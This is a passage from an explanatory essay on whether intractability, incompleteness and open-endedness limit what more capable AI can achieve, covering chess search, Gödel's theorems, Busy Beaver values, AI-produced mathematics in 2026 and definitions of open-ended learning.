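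This does not show that ordinary chess is hard, because the 8-by-8 game is finite and a large enough table could list the right move for every position. The theorem also covers arbitrary positions, including contrived ones that no real game would reach. In checkers, deciding who wins from an arbitrary position on an $n$-by-$n$ board is EXPTIME-complete, but nobody knows who wins from the natural starting position.

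These results also depend on the exact rules of the game. Robson's proof for Go assumes Japanese rules. If checkers has a limit on the number of moves between captures, and that limit grows polynomially with the board, a computer can work out who wins from any position using a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody has proved that this takes exponential time.

The theorems establish that no method can play perfectly and quickly on boards of every size, whether a person or a machine uses it. A short rule for perfect play on the ordinary chessboard could still exist, but it would have to depend on something specific to that size.

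### What more computing buys a chess player

Suppose every chess position offers 35 legal moves. A program that looks $d$ half-moves ahead, where a half-move is one player's turn, then has to examine about $35^d$ positions, and each further half-move multiplies the work by 35. So a million times as much computing buys

$$\frac{\log 1{,}000{,}000}{\log 35}\approx 3.9$$

or about 4 further half-moves. Alpha-beta pruning improves on this. The program abandons a move as soon as it finds one reply that makes the move worse than an alternative it has already examined. If it always happens to examine the best moves first, the work falls to about $35^{d/2}$, and the same million-fold increase buys about 8 half-moves. Assuming 30 legal moves per position changes the answers only slightly, to 4.1 and 8.1.

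At a depth of 8 half-moves, ideal pruning cuts the work from about two trillion positions to a few million. The better method therefore helps nearly as much as a million times more hardware would, and the saving grows with depth. But even with ideal pruning, searching 40 half-moves deep instead of 20 takes $35^{10}$, or nearly $3\times10^{15}$, times as much computing.

A chess game can last hundreds of half-moves, so a program exhausts its computing budget long before it can search to the end. The headroom is practically endless, but the returns are logarithmic, because multiplying the computing budget by a given factor adds only a fixed amount of search depth. Ratings in Hex and Connect Four followed the same logarithmic pattern until play was nearly perfect.

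### Routes, clauses and ciphers

Intractable problems differ in how much an agent loses by falling short of the exact answer. The travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is as hard to solve exactly as any problem in NP. Gwern Branwen notes in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that people have nevertheless solved instances of up to 85,900 cities exactly. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they have found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.

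People can know this without knowing the shortest route, because they can calculate a lower limit on the length of any route. For example, every route has to enter and leave each city, so its length is at least half the total of the distances from each city to its two nearest neighbours. Programs use much tighter limits. On a 1,000-kilometre trip, a gap of 0.0474% is less than 500 metres, so a vastly more intelligent planner could find good routes faster but could hardly make them shorter.

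Max-3SAT leaves a much larger gap. Each clause in the problem rules out one of the eight possible settings of three true-or-false variables, and the aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Setting every variable by flipping a coin satisfies 87.5% of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to satisfy any fixed share of clauses above 87.5%, such as 88%, even on problems where some setting satisfies all of them. Those problems have 12.5 points of headroom above the coin-flip average.

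An attempt to break a cipher gains nothing until it succeeds. A 128-bit key has about $3.4\times10^{38}$ possible values, and in a well-designed cipher an almost correct key produces gibberish, just as any other wrong key does. An attacker who tried a trillion keys a second for a billion years would cover about one ten-billionth of them, almost certainly without reading anything. The same attacker could try every 56-bit key in 20 hours. More computing power therefore gains the attacker almost nothing over an enormous range, until there is enough to find the key and read the whole message.

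A better method can move that threshold. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on large numbers being hard to factor into primes. Trying every divisor of an $n$-digit number takes roughly $2^n$ steps, whereas the fastest known method takes roughly $2^{n^{1/3}}$, according to Aaronson, which is still far from polynomial. Nobody has proved that a polynomial method for ordinary computers is impossible, and one exists for quantum computers.

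### The argument from intractability

Some critics argue that intractability will keep even very capable AI from achieving much more than people do. In Branwen's reconstruction of the argument, most tasks that matter are in hard complexity classes, and agents can solve hard problems only at small sizes. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger problems than the others, gains only slightly more from them, and never turns this into a large advantage.

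Branwen finds versions of this argument in essays by Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold. Naam points out that chemists can buy trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, yet still find molecules hard to simulate. He also supposes that designing a mind of intelligence $N$ takes $N^2$ units of work. If the team that built an AI has intelligence 1 and the AI has intelligence 2, the AI could then design a mind of intelligence $\sqrt2$, about 1.4, which is only 70% of its own.

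As Branwen objects, the AI could copy itself and get 100%. Naam's calculation also holds the AI's resources fixed, although a successful agent can usually obtain more. And if the work grows as $N^2$, a million times more computing power allows problems a thousand times larger. The argument is stronger for exponential problems, where the same increase in computing power might raise the largest solvable size only from 100 to 120.

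Complexity theory also gives no reason to expect AI to stop near the human level. Aaronson stresses that the problems theorists call intractable are generally at least as hard for people as for computers. Two agents can face the same limit and still perform very differently below it. Chess and Go are intractable in their general form, yet programs have far surpassed people at both.

Another reply is that typical cases are often much easier than the worst ones. Branwen cites a planning program that solved a problem with 1.12 million true-or-false variables and 108 million clauses. Naam had used protein folding as an example of a hard problem, but DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the shapes of many natural proteins without a method that works for every case. Sometimes a problem's structure makes it easy to solve. Many programs try one arrangement after another and need exponential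 time to conclude that 1,001 pigeons cannot fit in 1,000 holes with no more than one in each, while a person can see this at once by counting.

Not all problems get easier in this way. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* plays down complexity theory because its results mainly concern deterministic methods that must work for every instance. Aaronson answers such criticism by pointing out that theorists have also studied average cases extensively since the 1980s. Almost all of them believe that some NP problems are hard on average, and modern cryptography relies on this. In the LessWrong discussion of Branwen's *Complexity no bar to AI*, one commenter called complexity "a decent heuristic", especially for the average difficulty of finding approximate answers. That seems fair, since average difficulty is closer than the worst case to what an agent will face.

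Approximate answers are often good enough. Chemists, for instance, use approximations because the exact physics is too hard to compute. Approximation also works for delivery routes, where a nearly optimal answer is worth nearly as much as an optimal one, but not for a cipher key, which has to be exactly right.

An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow markings on the floor. Spies rarely need to factor large numbers when they can intercept a computer in the post, tap a cable or steal the key. These methods bypass the mathematical problem, so a proof that the cipher is hard to break does not protect the message against them.

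Finally, Branwen argues that slight differences in performance can decide contests. A player who wins 55% of single games, with no draws possible, will win about 84% of 101-game matches and more than 99.9% of 1,001-game matches. Small gains can also accumulate, as when an investor earns an extra 1% a year. But this reply depends on how performance is rewarded. A delivery company that shortens its routes by 1% saves about 1% of its fuel, which matters much more if its rivals have thin profit margins than if it has no rivals.

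Branwen says that any one of these objections defeats the argument. They do defeat it as a general limit on AI, because the argument fails if any of its steps fails. But they do not show that more intelligence would bring large gains on any particular task, and some tasks do have the logarithmic returns that the critics describe. Branwen accepts that setting limits would require a much more detailed analysis, linking computing resources to performance and performance to real consequences.

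### Better algorithms found by AI

The pruning example shows that a better algorithm can be worth an enormous amount of hardware. AI systems have recently begun to find better algorithms. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, combines language models with an evolutionary search. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve*, a person first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs.

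The language models then propose changes to the code. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system compiles and scores each new program and returns only the best correct ones to a database, where later rounds get their starting programs. It also keeps the programs varied so the search does not settle too early on one approach. This method suits problems like those in NP, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

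Matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the computing in machine learning and graphics, is an example. The school method for multiplying two 2-by-2 tables of numbers uses 8 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use 7, and applying his method twice multiplies 4-by-4 tables with $7^2=49$. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 when the entries are complex numbers. That saves only 2%, but the saving compounds when a program splits a large table into blocks and applies the method repeatedly. Six rounds on a 4,096-by-4,096 table save about 12% of the multiplications. Across the 54 table sizes it tried, AlphaEvolve beat the best known result for 14, matched it for 38, and fell short for two.

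The number of steps needed to multiply two very large $n \times n$ matrices grows roughly as $n^\omega$, and nobody knows the smallest possible value of $\omega$. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has $n^2$ entries. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the best proven upper limit from 2.371339 to 2.371177. About 0.000097 of the reduction came from their own optimisation method and about 0.000065 from AlphaEvolve's refinements to it. For matrices with a million rows, the whole reduction would save about 0.2% of the steps if all else were equal. It has no practical use, because methods of this kind are only faster on impossibly large matrices.

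The previous two improvements, in 2024 and 2025, lowered the limit by 0.000314 and 0.000213. These shrinking gains do not show that $\omega$ itself is close to 2.371, because all the improvements of the past 40 years have relied on one technique, the laser method. That technique may be nearly exhausted while the problem still has plenty of headroom. The difficulty of extending the laser method also grows doubly exponentially with the number of levels. Dupont and colleagues went one level deeper than before, which raised the number of quantities to optimise from about 25,000 to 7 million.

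## Mathematics: fixed rules and endless problems

A computer with enough time and memory could solve every problem in the last section, but it could never finish mathematics, even though the rules of mathematics are as strict as those of chess. A proof starts from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and proceeds by fixed rules of inference, so a computer can check each step. A theorem is a statement that has such a proof.

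A field can have infinitely many theorems and still be exhaustible. Presburger arithmetic, which covers statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication, is an example. A single method, though sometimes very slow, can decide whether any given statement in it is true. Once multiplication is included, no such method exists.

### Gödel's first incompleteness theorem

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that every system of axioms of a certain kind leaves some question about whole numbers open. The system must be strong enough for basic arithmetic, a computer must be able to list its axioms, and it must be consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from it. (Gödel's original proof assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.)

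Gödel gave every formula and every proof in the system, T, a number, which turned "this formula has a proof in T" into a statement about numbers. He then built a statement G that is true exactly when T contains no proof of G. If T did contain a proof of G, a calculation inside T could confirm that the proof exists. That confirmation would be a disproof of G, so T would contain a contradiction. If T is consistent, it therefore contains no proof of G, and G is true. If T also has no false theorems about numbers, it contains no disproof of G either.

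Mathematicians can add G as a new axiom, but the larger system also leaves some statement undecided. A more natural axiom to add is the statement that T is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so anyone who trusts T can add this axiom and obtain a stronger system.

In work published in 1939, Alan Turing repeated this step, adding a consistency statement to T, another to the result, and so on. He then pooled the axioms from these infinitely many stages and continued from there. He found that every true statement of the form "all whole numbers pass this test", where a computer can run the test on any one number, can be proved at the stage just after the first infinite one. In 1962 Solomon Feferman used a stronger kind of axiom, roughly that whatever the earlier system proves is true, and found that every true statement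 of arithmetic can be proved this way.

These results are compatible with Gödel's because they depend on a choice that no program can make correctly in general. At an infinite stage, someone has to supply a program that lists the axioms collected so far, and many programs can describe the same stage. Turing's proof uses a program that is a legitimate description only if the statement in question is true, so a mathematician would already have to know that the statement is true to know that the description is legitimate.

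### Gödel's disjunction about minds and machines

In his 1951 Gibbs lecture to the American Mathematical Society, Gödel described mathematics as inexhaustible. He argued that anyone who sees that a set of axioms is correct also sees that it is consistent, and so knows something that does not follow from the axioms. Therefore no list of axioms is enough to prove everything that its author can recognise as true.

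Gödel concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind could ever solve, or both. If a person's mathematical ability matched that of some machine, the incompleteness theorem would apply to the machine, and the person would also be unable to answer the questions the machine left open. Gödel leaned towards the first possibility but did not claim to have proved it. Others have tried to derive it from the theorem alone. The usual objection is that a person could be a machine without being able to tell that the machine is consistent.

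A computer program working alone is a finite machine, so it does not have the escape that Gödel hoped for. If such a program never outputs a false statement about whole numbers, there is some true statement about them that it will never output, however capable it is. A better program could output more of these truths, but it would also miss some.

### The Busy Beaver function

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that works on an endless tape of squares, each holding 0 or 1. At each step the machine reads one square, and a small table fixes what it writes there, which way it moves, and whether it halts or enters another of its states. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) defines $S(n)$ as the largest number of steps that any halting machine with $n$ states takes when started on a tape of zeros. The first four values are 1, 6,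 21 and 107.

Each value is a definite whole number, but no program can compute them all. If one could, a Turing machine with some fixed number of states could run it. About $\log_2 N$ more states would be enough to write $N$ on the tape as input, and a few more would let the machine count up to $S(N)$ before halting. For large $N$, the total is less than $N$. A machine with fewer than $N$ states would then halt after more than $S(N)$ steps, which contradicts the definition of $S(N)$.

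The fifth value was proved more than 40 years after the fourth. As *BusyBeaver(5) is 47,176,870* (2024) recounts, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine in 1990 that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and people suspected that no other five-state machine ran longer before halting. Proving this meant showing that every machine that runs longer never halts. There are about 17 trillion possible tables for five states. An online collaboration, made up mostly of volunteers, cut these to 181,385,789 machines and settled whether each one halts. Most of those that never halt behave in recognisable ways, such as repeating a loop, so programs could sort them in bulk, but a dozen or so needed individual proofs. The collaboration finished in 2024 and checked the whole proof with Coq, a program that verifies proofs.

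The sixth value is much further from being determined. A machine found in 2022 runs for so many steps that, according to Quanta Magazine (2025), nobody could write the number in decimal notation even with a digit on every atom in the universe. A contributor known as mxdys raised the lower bound twice in June 2025, and the record machine takes more than $2\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow5$ steps. This number is the value of a tower of powers of two, $2^{2^{2^{\cdots}}}$. The height of that tower is itself the value of a tower 65,536 twos high.

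According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*, finding the exact value also means solving a problem that resembles the Collatz conjecture, because of a six-state machine called Antihydra. In effect, the machine starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It halts only if at some point it has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, so Antihydra almost certainly runs for ever, but nobody knows how to prove it. The April issue of the bbchallenge wiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly digest of Busy Beaver research, reports 1,104 undecided six-state machines, down from 1,161.

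A contest to find the longest-running six-state machine therefore has a skill ceiling, but a contestant who reached it might never know. For large enough machines, the usual axioms cannot determine the ceiling. The February issue of the bbchallenge wiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports a 372-state machine that never halts, though nobody can prove this from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. Peano arithmetic therefore cannot determine $S(372)$, because anyone who could prove its value from those axioms could run the machine for that many steps, see that it had not stopped, and so prove that it never halts. The same argument with a 493-state machine shows that the usual axioms of set theory cannot determine $S(493)$, even with an extra assumption about very large infinite sets.

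### Stronger axioms and shorter proofs

New axioms can also shorten the proofs of theorems that were already provable. Gödel announced in 1936 that a stronger system can shorten some proofs by more than any amount fixed in advance. A later version of the theorem concerns a system T, an axiom A that T neither proves nor refutes, and any function $f$ that a computer can calculate, however fast it grows. T has infinitely many theorems whose shortest proof in T is longer than $f(L)$, where $L$ is the length of their shortest proof once A is added.

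For any statement B, the statement "A or B" follows at once from A, so with A as an axiom it has a proof only slightly longer than B itself. If dropping A never lengthened a proof beyond $f(L)$, a computer could find out whether T proves "A or B" by checking every proof up to a known length. But T proves "A or B" exactly when B follows from T together with the denial of A. The computer could therefore also decide what follows from that second system, which is impossible for a consistent system containing arithmetic.

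For example, one can construct a statement that is true exactly when T contains no proof of it shorter than $10^{100}$ symbols. If T is consistent, the statement is true, and T contains a proof of it, since a computer could in principle check every shorter candidate. That proof must have at least $10^{100}$ symbols, more than anyone could write. Adding the consistency of T as an axiom shortens the proof to a few pages.

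Logicians designed that statement to be awkward, but more natural examples exist. Harvey Friedman studied a game in which a player draws a sequence of trees, which are branching diagrams with dots in three colours. The first tree has at most one dot, the second at most two, and so on, and no tree may reappear inside a later one. A short argument using infinite sets shows that the sequence must end. A proof by finite arithmetic alone also exists, but it has more symbols than the number written as a tower of exponents made of 1,000 twos.

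If a theorem's shortest proof from a given set of axioms would outlast the universe, an agent limited to those axioms cannot prove it in practice. A new axiom can make a short proof possible where more computing would not help. Lemmas, the intermediate results that mathematicians prove once and then reuse, can have a similar effect without new axioms, since removing them can lengthen a proof by a tower of exponentials. Because the speed-up theorem applies again to each enlarged system, the gains from new axioms never run out.

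Unlike a lemma, a new axiom can make a system inconsistent. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so anything could then be proved in a few steps, and proofs would no longer show that a statement is true. Much of the skill lies in judging which axioms to trust, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

### Tests that run out

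A math test has a finite list of questions, so an agent can answer them all while the subject still has problems left to solve. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, is a set of hard problems whose answers a computer can check. When its hardest part, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of its 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

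Epoch had made the corrected set in June, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The 5% and the 97.6% therefore come from somewhat different tests, though the corrections could hardly explain so large a gap. Errors also lower the score a perfect solver would get, because a correct solution earns no credit when the answer key is wrong.

Unsolved problems make a harder test, since nobody can supply the answers in advance. Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions, many of them still open. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that one of the company's models disproved his unit-distance conjecture in May 2026. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI followed this with ten results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. A list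 of open problems is also finite, but solving one can lead to new questions, whereas a correct answer on FrontierMath does not.

### OpenAI's manuscripts and the checks on them

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that it had expanded this kind of evaluation after its existing mathematics benchmarks saturated. If each family answers one problem, about one problem in eleven led to a published result, though the true success rate could be higher because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by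 ChatGPT Pro.

Some of the claims concern the limits of computation. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the computer science results, includes a method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of at most 2.25, below the 2.371177 reached with the laser method. If the claim is right, the problem had headroom beyond that technique. With the new exponent, multiplying matrices with a million rows would take about a fifth as many steps, all else being equal.

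Another manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that the conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is hard to find approximate solutions even slightly better than those a standard technique already gives. If correct, the proof would lower the known limit on what fast methods can achieve. The model's results thus include a claimed limit on what any efficient program can do, as well as faster programs.

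OpenAI warned that some of the results could have problems. It had translated only about 42% of the main results into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He has asked OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve.

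A Lean check shows that a proof has no logical gaps, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and published a Lean proof with the paper. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

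OpenAI next announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists on a committee convened by the company accepted the proof on 10 November. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked whether the Lean code, about a million lines long, addresses the right problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. It builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have completed the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, the AI's advantage was mainly how much difficult work it could do, and the result is weak evidence that it reasoned better than the best people.

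The largest and least settled claim is an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof in November and published it in Lean. In late November, Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), relaying a *Financial Times* report, described the proof as still under assessment, though some members of the Lean community were fully confident in it. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reported that researchers had verified it, but gave no details of who they were or how they did it.

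These checks leave individual results in doubt but make it unlikely that none of them hold up. The Lean proofs are the strongest evidence, but they cover less than half of the October release. Even if many of the results fail, the rest suggest that human mathematicians in 2025 were far below the ceiling on problems they had worked on for years.

### Whether endless theorems are worth having

Most true statements are dull. Anyone can produce new theorems all day by adding pairs of long numbers, but nobody would want them. Gödel's statement G, which is true but unprovable in its formal system, is of little interest except as proof that such statements exist. An endless supply of theorems may therefore have only a limited amount of value.

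If mathematicians ranked all theorems by value and each was worth half as much as the one before, the whole infinite list would be worth only twice as much as the first theorem. If the theorem in position $k$ were instead worth $1/k$ as much as the first, the total would grow without limit, but slowly. The first million theorems would be worth about 14.4 times as much as the first, and the second million would add only about 0.7 times the first theorem's value. Incompleteness has no bearing on which of these lists, if either, resembles mathematics.

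Applications are one reason to think the value falls slowly. Mathematicians often cannot tell in advance which theorems will matter. G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had yet found a warlike use for number theory, and within four decades it was the basis of a new kind of encryption. Einstein used Bernhard Riemann's geometry of curved spaces in his theory of gravity about 60 years after Riemann developed it. But these cases are famous because they succeeded, and most pure mathematics has had no such use. A celebrated theorem can also change little in practice. Witten calls the Yang–Mills proof a "very important milestone" but doubts that it will affect how physicists work, since experiments had already given them good reason to trust the theory.

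The history of pure mathematics suggests that the list of interesting questions is not fixed. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s by linking two distant areas of mathematics, and his methods let mathematicians attack problems that had been out of reach. Some unprovable statements also arise naturally. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that certain sequences of whole numbers, which grow enormously at first, always eventually reach zero, and logicians later showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. Mathematicians differ in which questions interest them, and one with more knowledge may find value in theorems that look pointless now.

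This reply relies on someone understanding the proofs, because new questions usually come from seeing why a theorem is true. The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that apparently no human had understood almost any of the proofs. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, told the *Financial Times* that one of the proofs had simplified his research, but he did not know whether anyone understood it. He could still use the theorem as a step in his work, so a proof that nobody understands is worth something. But if most of the value lies in understanding, the limit for now is how fast people can absorb new proofs. That would be a shortage of another input, as in Jones's model of research, and it would ease if AI systems learned to explain their proofs or pursue the new questions themselves.

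## How researchers define and test open-endedness

Mathematics never runs out of theorems, but many are dull and some may be beyond human understanding. So an endless supply of new things is not enough to make a task world open-ended in any useful sense. Researchers have tried to define exactly what else is needed, but they disagree about whether the answer depends on the observer, and some doubt that measuring open-endedness is a sensible aim.

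### From artificial life to necessary conditions

The idea of open-endedness comes from artificial life, a field that studies life-like processes by building them, often as computer simulations. Life on Earth began with something like a single cell and went on to produce photosynthesis, flight and human intelligence. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) compares this history to a single run of an algorithm that never seems to finish. Ordinary evolutionary algorithms, which breed candidate solutions to a problem and keep the best, usually find an answer or get stuck within a few days.

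Starting in the 1990s, researchers built simulated worlds such as Tierra, Avida and Geb, hoping that the creatures in them would keep growing more complex. Geb even passed the strictest version of a test based on activity statistics, a set of measurements Mark Bedau introduced in 1992. But Stanley and colleagues thought these worlds were clearly nothing like nature. The creatures learned to chase each other or grow faster, and did little else of interest.

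Stanley and Lehman's novelty search drops the goal and favours candidates that behave most differently from earlier ones. Simulated two-legged robots learned to walk this way, and on average they walked better than robots selected for walking ability. But novelty search eventually runs out of interesting new behaviours, because there are only so many interesting ways to walk. Stanley and colleagues concluded that the most powerful open-ended process would have to create new problems as well as new solutions. For example, trees were a solution to the problem of survival, and they later made the giraffe's way of life possible.

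In 2014 Soros and Stanley proposed four conditions that an evolving system must meet to be open-ended:

1. Individuals must meet some nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce, and so must the individual that starts the population.
2. New individuals must create new ways of meeting that criterion.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
4. The size and complexity that individuals can reach must have no limit in principle.

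Stanley later relaxed the third condition, allowing a system in which every individual interacts with every other. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How The Strictness Of The Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, tested the first condition by varying how strict the criterion was. Evolution stagnated when the criterion was extremely strict or completely relaxed, but settings in between could produce an orderly spread of new forms.

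In 2019 Hintze presented a simple evolving program and claimed that it met every requirement researchers had proposed for open-endedness. If he is right, the requirements are too weak to pick out what makes natural evolution remarkable. He argued that researchers should define complexity and diversity properly instead of pursuing open-endedness for its own sake. *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (Taylor, 2020) defends that pursuit.

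Researchers agree more about the signs of open-endedness than about its causes. *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) lists continuing production of useful novelty and continuing growth of complexity as signs. *Defining and simulating open-ended novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) roughly defines open-endedness as the ability to keep producing "novelty and/or complexity". Without a further requirement, random noise would meet this definition because it never repeats itself.

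### Novelty and learnability

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as aircraft designs, research papers or game-playing programs. After seeing the first $t$ artifacts, the observer predicts a later one, number $T$, and $\ell(t,T)$ measures how wrong the prediction is. The system is open-ended for that observer if the sequence is both novel and learnable.

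Novelty means that, whatever the observer has seen so far, a harder artifact to predict always lies further ahead:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Learnability means that seeing more of the sequence always improves the prediction of any given later artifact:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t'\ \text{with}\ t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

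$\mathbb{E}$ means the average over random outcomes. The made-up error values below fit both formulas because they increase along every row and decrease down every column.

| Artifacts seen so far | Error on the 4th | Error on the 5th | Error on the 6th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A television that shows only random static is not open-ended. Once the observer learns what static looks like on average, every picture is equally hard to predict, so the television does not meet the novelty requirement. If someone keeps switching it to new channels, each with its own unrelated kind of static, every change brings something new. But the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable.

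Hughes and colleagues also imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find each design new but could never grasp the principles behind it. An aerospace engineering student would find the designs surprising and instructive, so the system is open-ended for her. An alien superintelligence that already knew everything about aircraft would understand every design, but none would surprise it.

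The observer's measure of error reflects what is interesting about an artifact, which the formulas do not otherwise mention. A research student reading another laboratory's papers may ignore the font and pay close attention to a new method, so only errors about the method count for her. The observer must choose the measure without knowing the system. Otherwise, the observer could ignore the system's artifacts, invent others and call the system open-ended because the invented ones were instructive.

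### Whose surprise, and for how long

AlphaGo is one of Hughes and colleagues' main examples of an open-ended system. They treat the successive versions produced during training as its artifacts. Those versions came to beat the best humans with moves that professionals would seldom choose. AlphaGo is learnable because people can raise their win rate against it by studying its play. It stays novel because it keeps finding ways to beat even a person who has studied its earlier versions.

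Go is still a closed task world. An observer who already knew perfect play and judged each version of the program by its results against that play would never find one novel. An average player would eventually stop learning from the program because its style would become too strange to help her improve. Novelty and learnability also do not guarantee that a system explores everything. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this, citing the trick that lets amateurs beat superhuman Go programs.

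The same issue arises with OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts as with the average Go player. If people cannot understand the proofs, reading more of them may not help them anticipate later ones. The manuscripts could then remain novel indefinitely without being open-ended for human readers, although another AI system might learn from them.

Open-endedness also depends on the length of observation. A system is infinitely open-ended if it stays open-ended however long the observer watches, and finitely open-ended if it does so only up to some time horizon. Hughes and colleagues put the horizon at about one month for AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world. They expect POET, which invents obstacle courses for its agents, to level off eventually too.

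Limited memory can end open-endedness before the material runs out. For someone reading Wikipedia in a well-chosen order, each article at first makes later ones easier to follow. Once her memory is full, she starts to forget earlier articles. If she has forgotten what a derivative is, an article on the chain rule becomes harder, and the sequence is no longer learnable for her. If she reads only about one narrow branch of cryptography, she will eventually understand every article, and the sequence will no longer be novel to her.

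A more serious problem is that both formulas can hold when there is nothing useful to learn. Suppose a program flips a fair coin forever and reports a running total, adding 1 for heads and subtracting 1 for tails. The best prediction of a later total is the latest one seen, and the average squared error is exactly $T-t$. This gives the numbers in the table above, so the running total is novel and learnable. It would be open-ended for that observer, although it is pure chance and studying it would not help anyone do anything better.

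### How much information a reward takes

In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) raise a similar objection, that an agent can keep generating novel and learnable ways of acting without gaining any information that improves its performance. They replace the observer with the agent itself and ask how much it must know to earn a given reward.

Their definition covers bandits, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In a bandit, an agent repeatedly chooses an action (an "arm") and receives a reward that depends on the action, on unknown facts about the environment, and on chance. The bit-equivalent of a reward level $\rho$ is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to earn $\rho$ on average:

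$$B_\rho=\inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho}\ \mathbb{I}(\theta;A)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts, $A$ for the chosen action and $\bar r_\theta(A)$ for its average reward. The mutual information $\mathbb{I}(\theta;A)$ measures how much the choice depends on the facts, and is zero if the agent chooses without regard to them. "Inf" means the lowest value among all ways of choosing that earn at least $\rho$. Zhu and Van Roy measure information in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

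Suppose one of two machines always pays 1 and the other pays nothing, and the agent does not know which is which. It can earn 0.5 on average by guessing, so the bit-equivalent of a 0.5 reward is zero. Earning 0.75 on average takes 0.13 nats of information about which machine pays, enough to choose correctly three times in four. Earning 1 every time takes 0.69 nats, or one bit, which identifies the paying machine with certainty.

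To judge an agent $\pi$ over its first $T$ steps, Zhu and Van Roy average the bit-equivalents of the rewards it expects at each step:

$$\overline B_T(\pi)=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}B_{\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{t+1}]}$$

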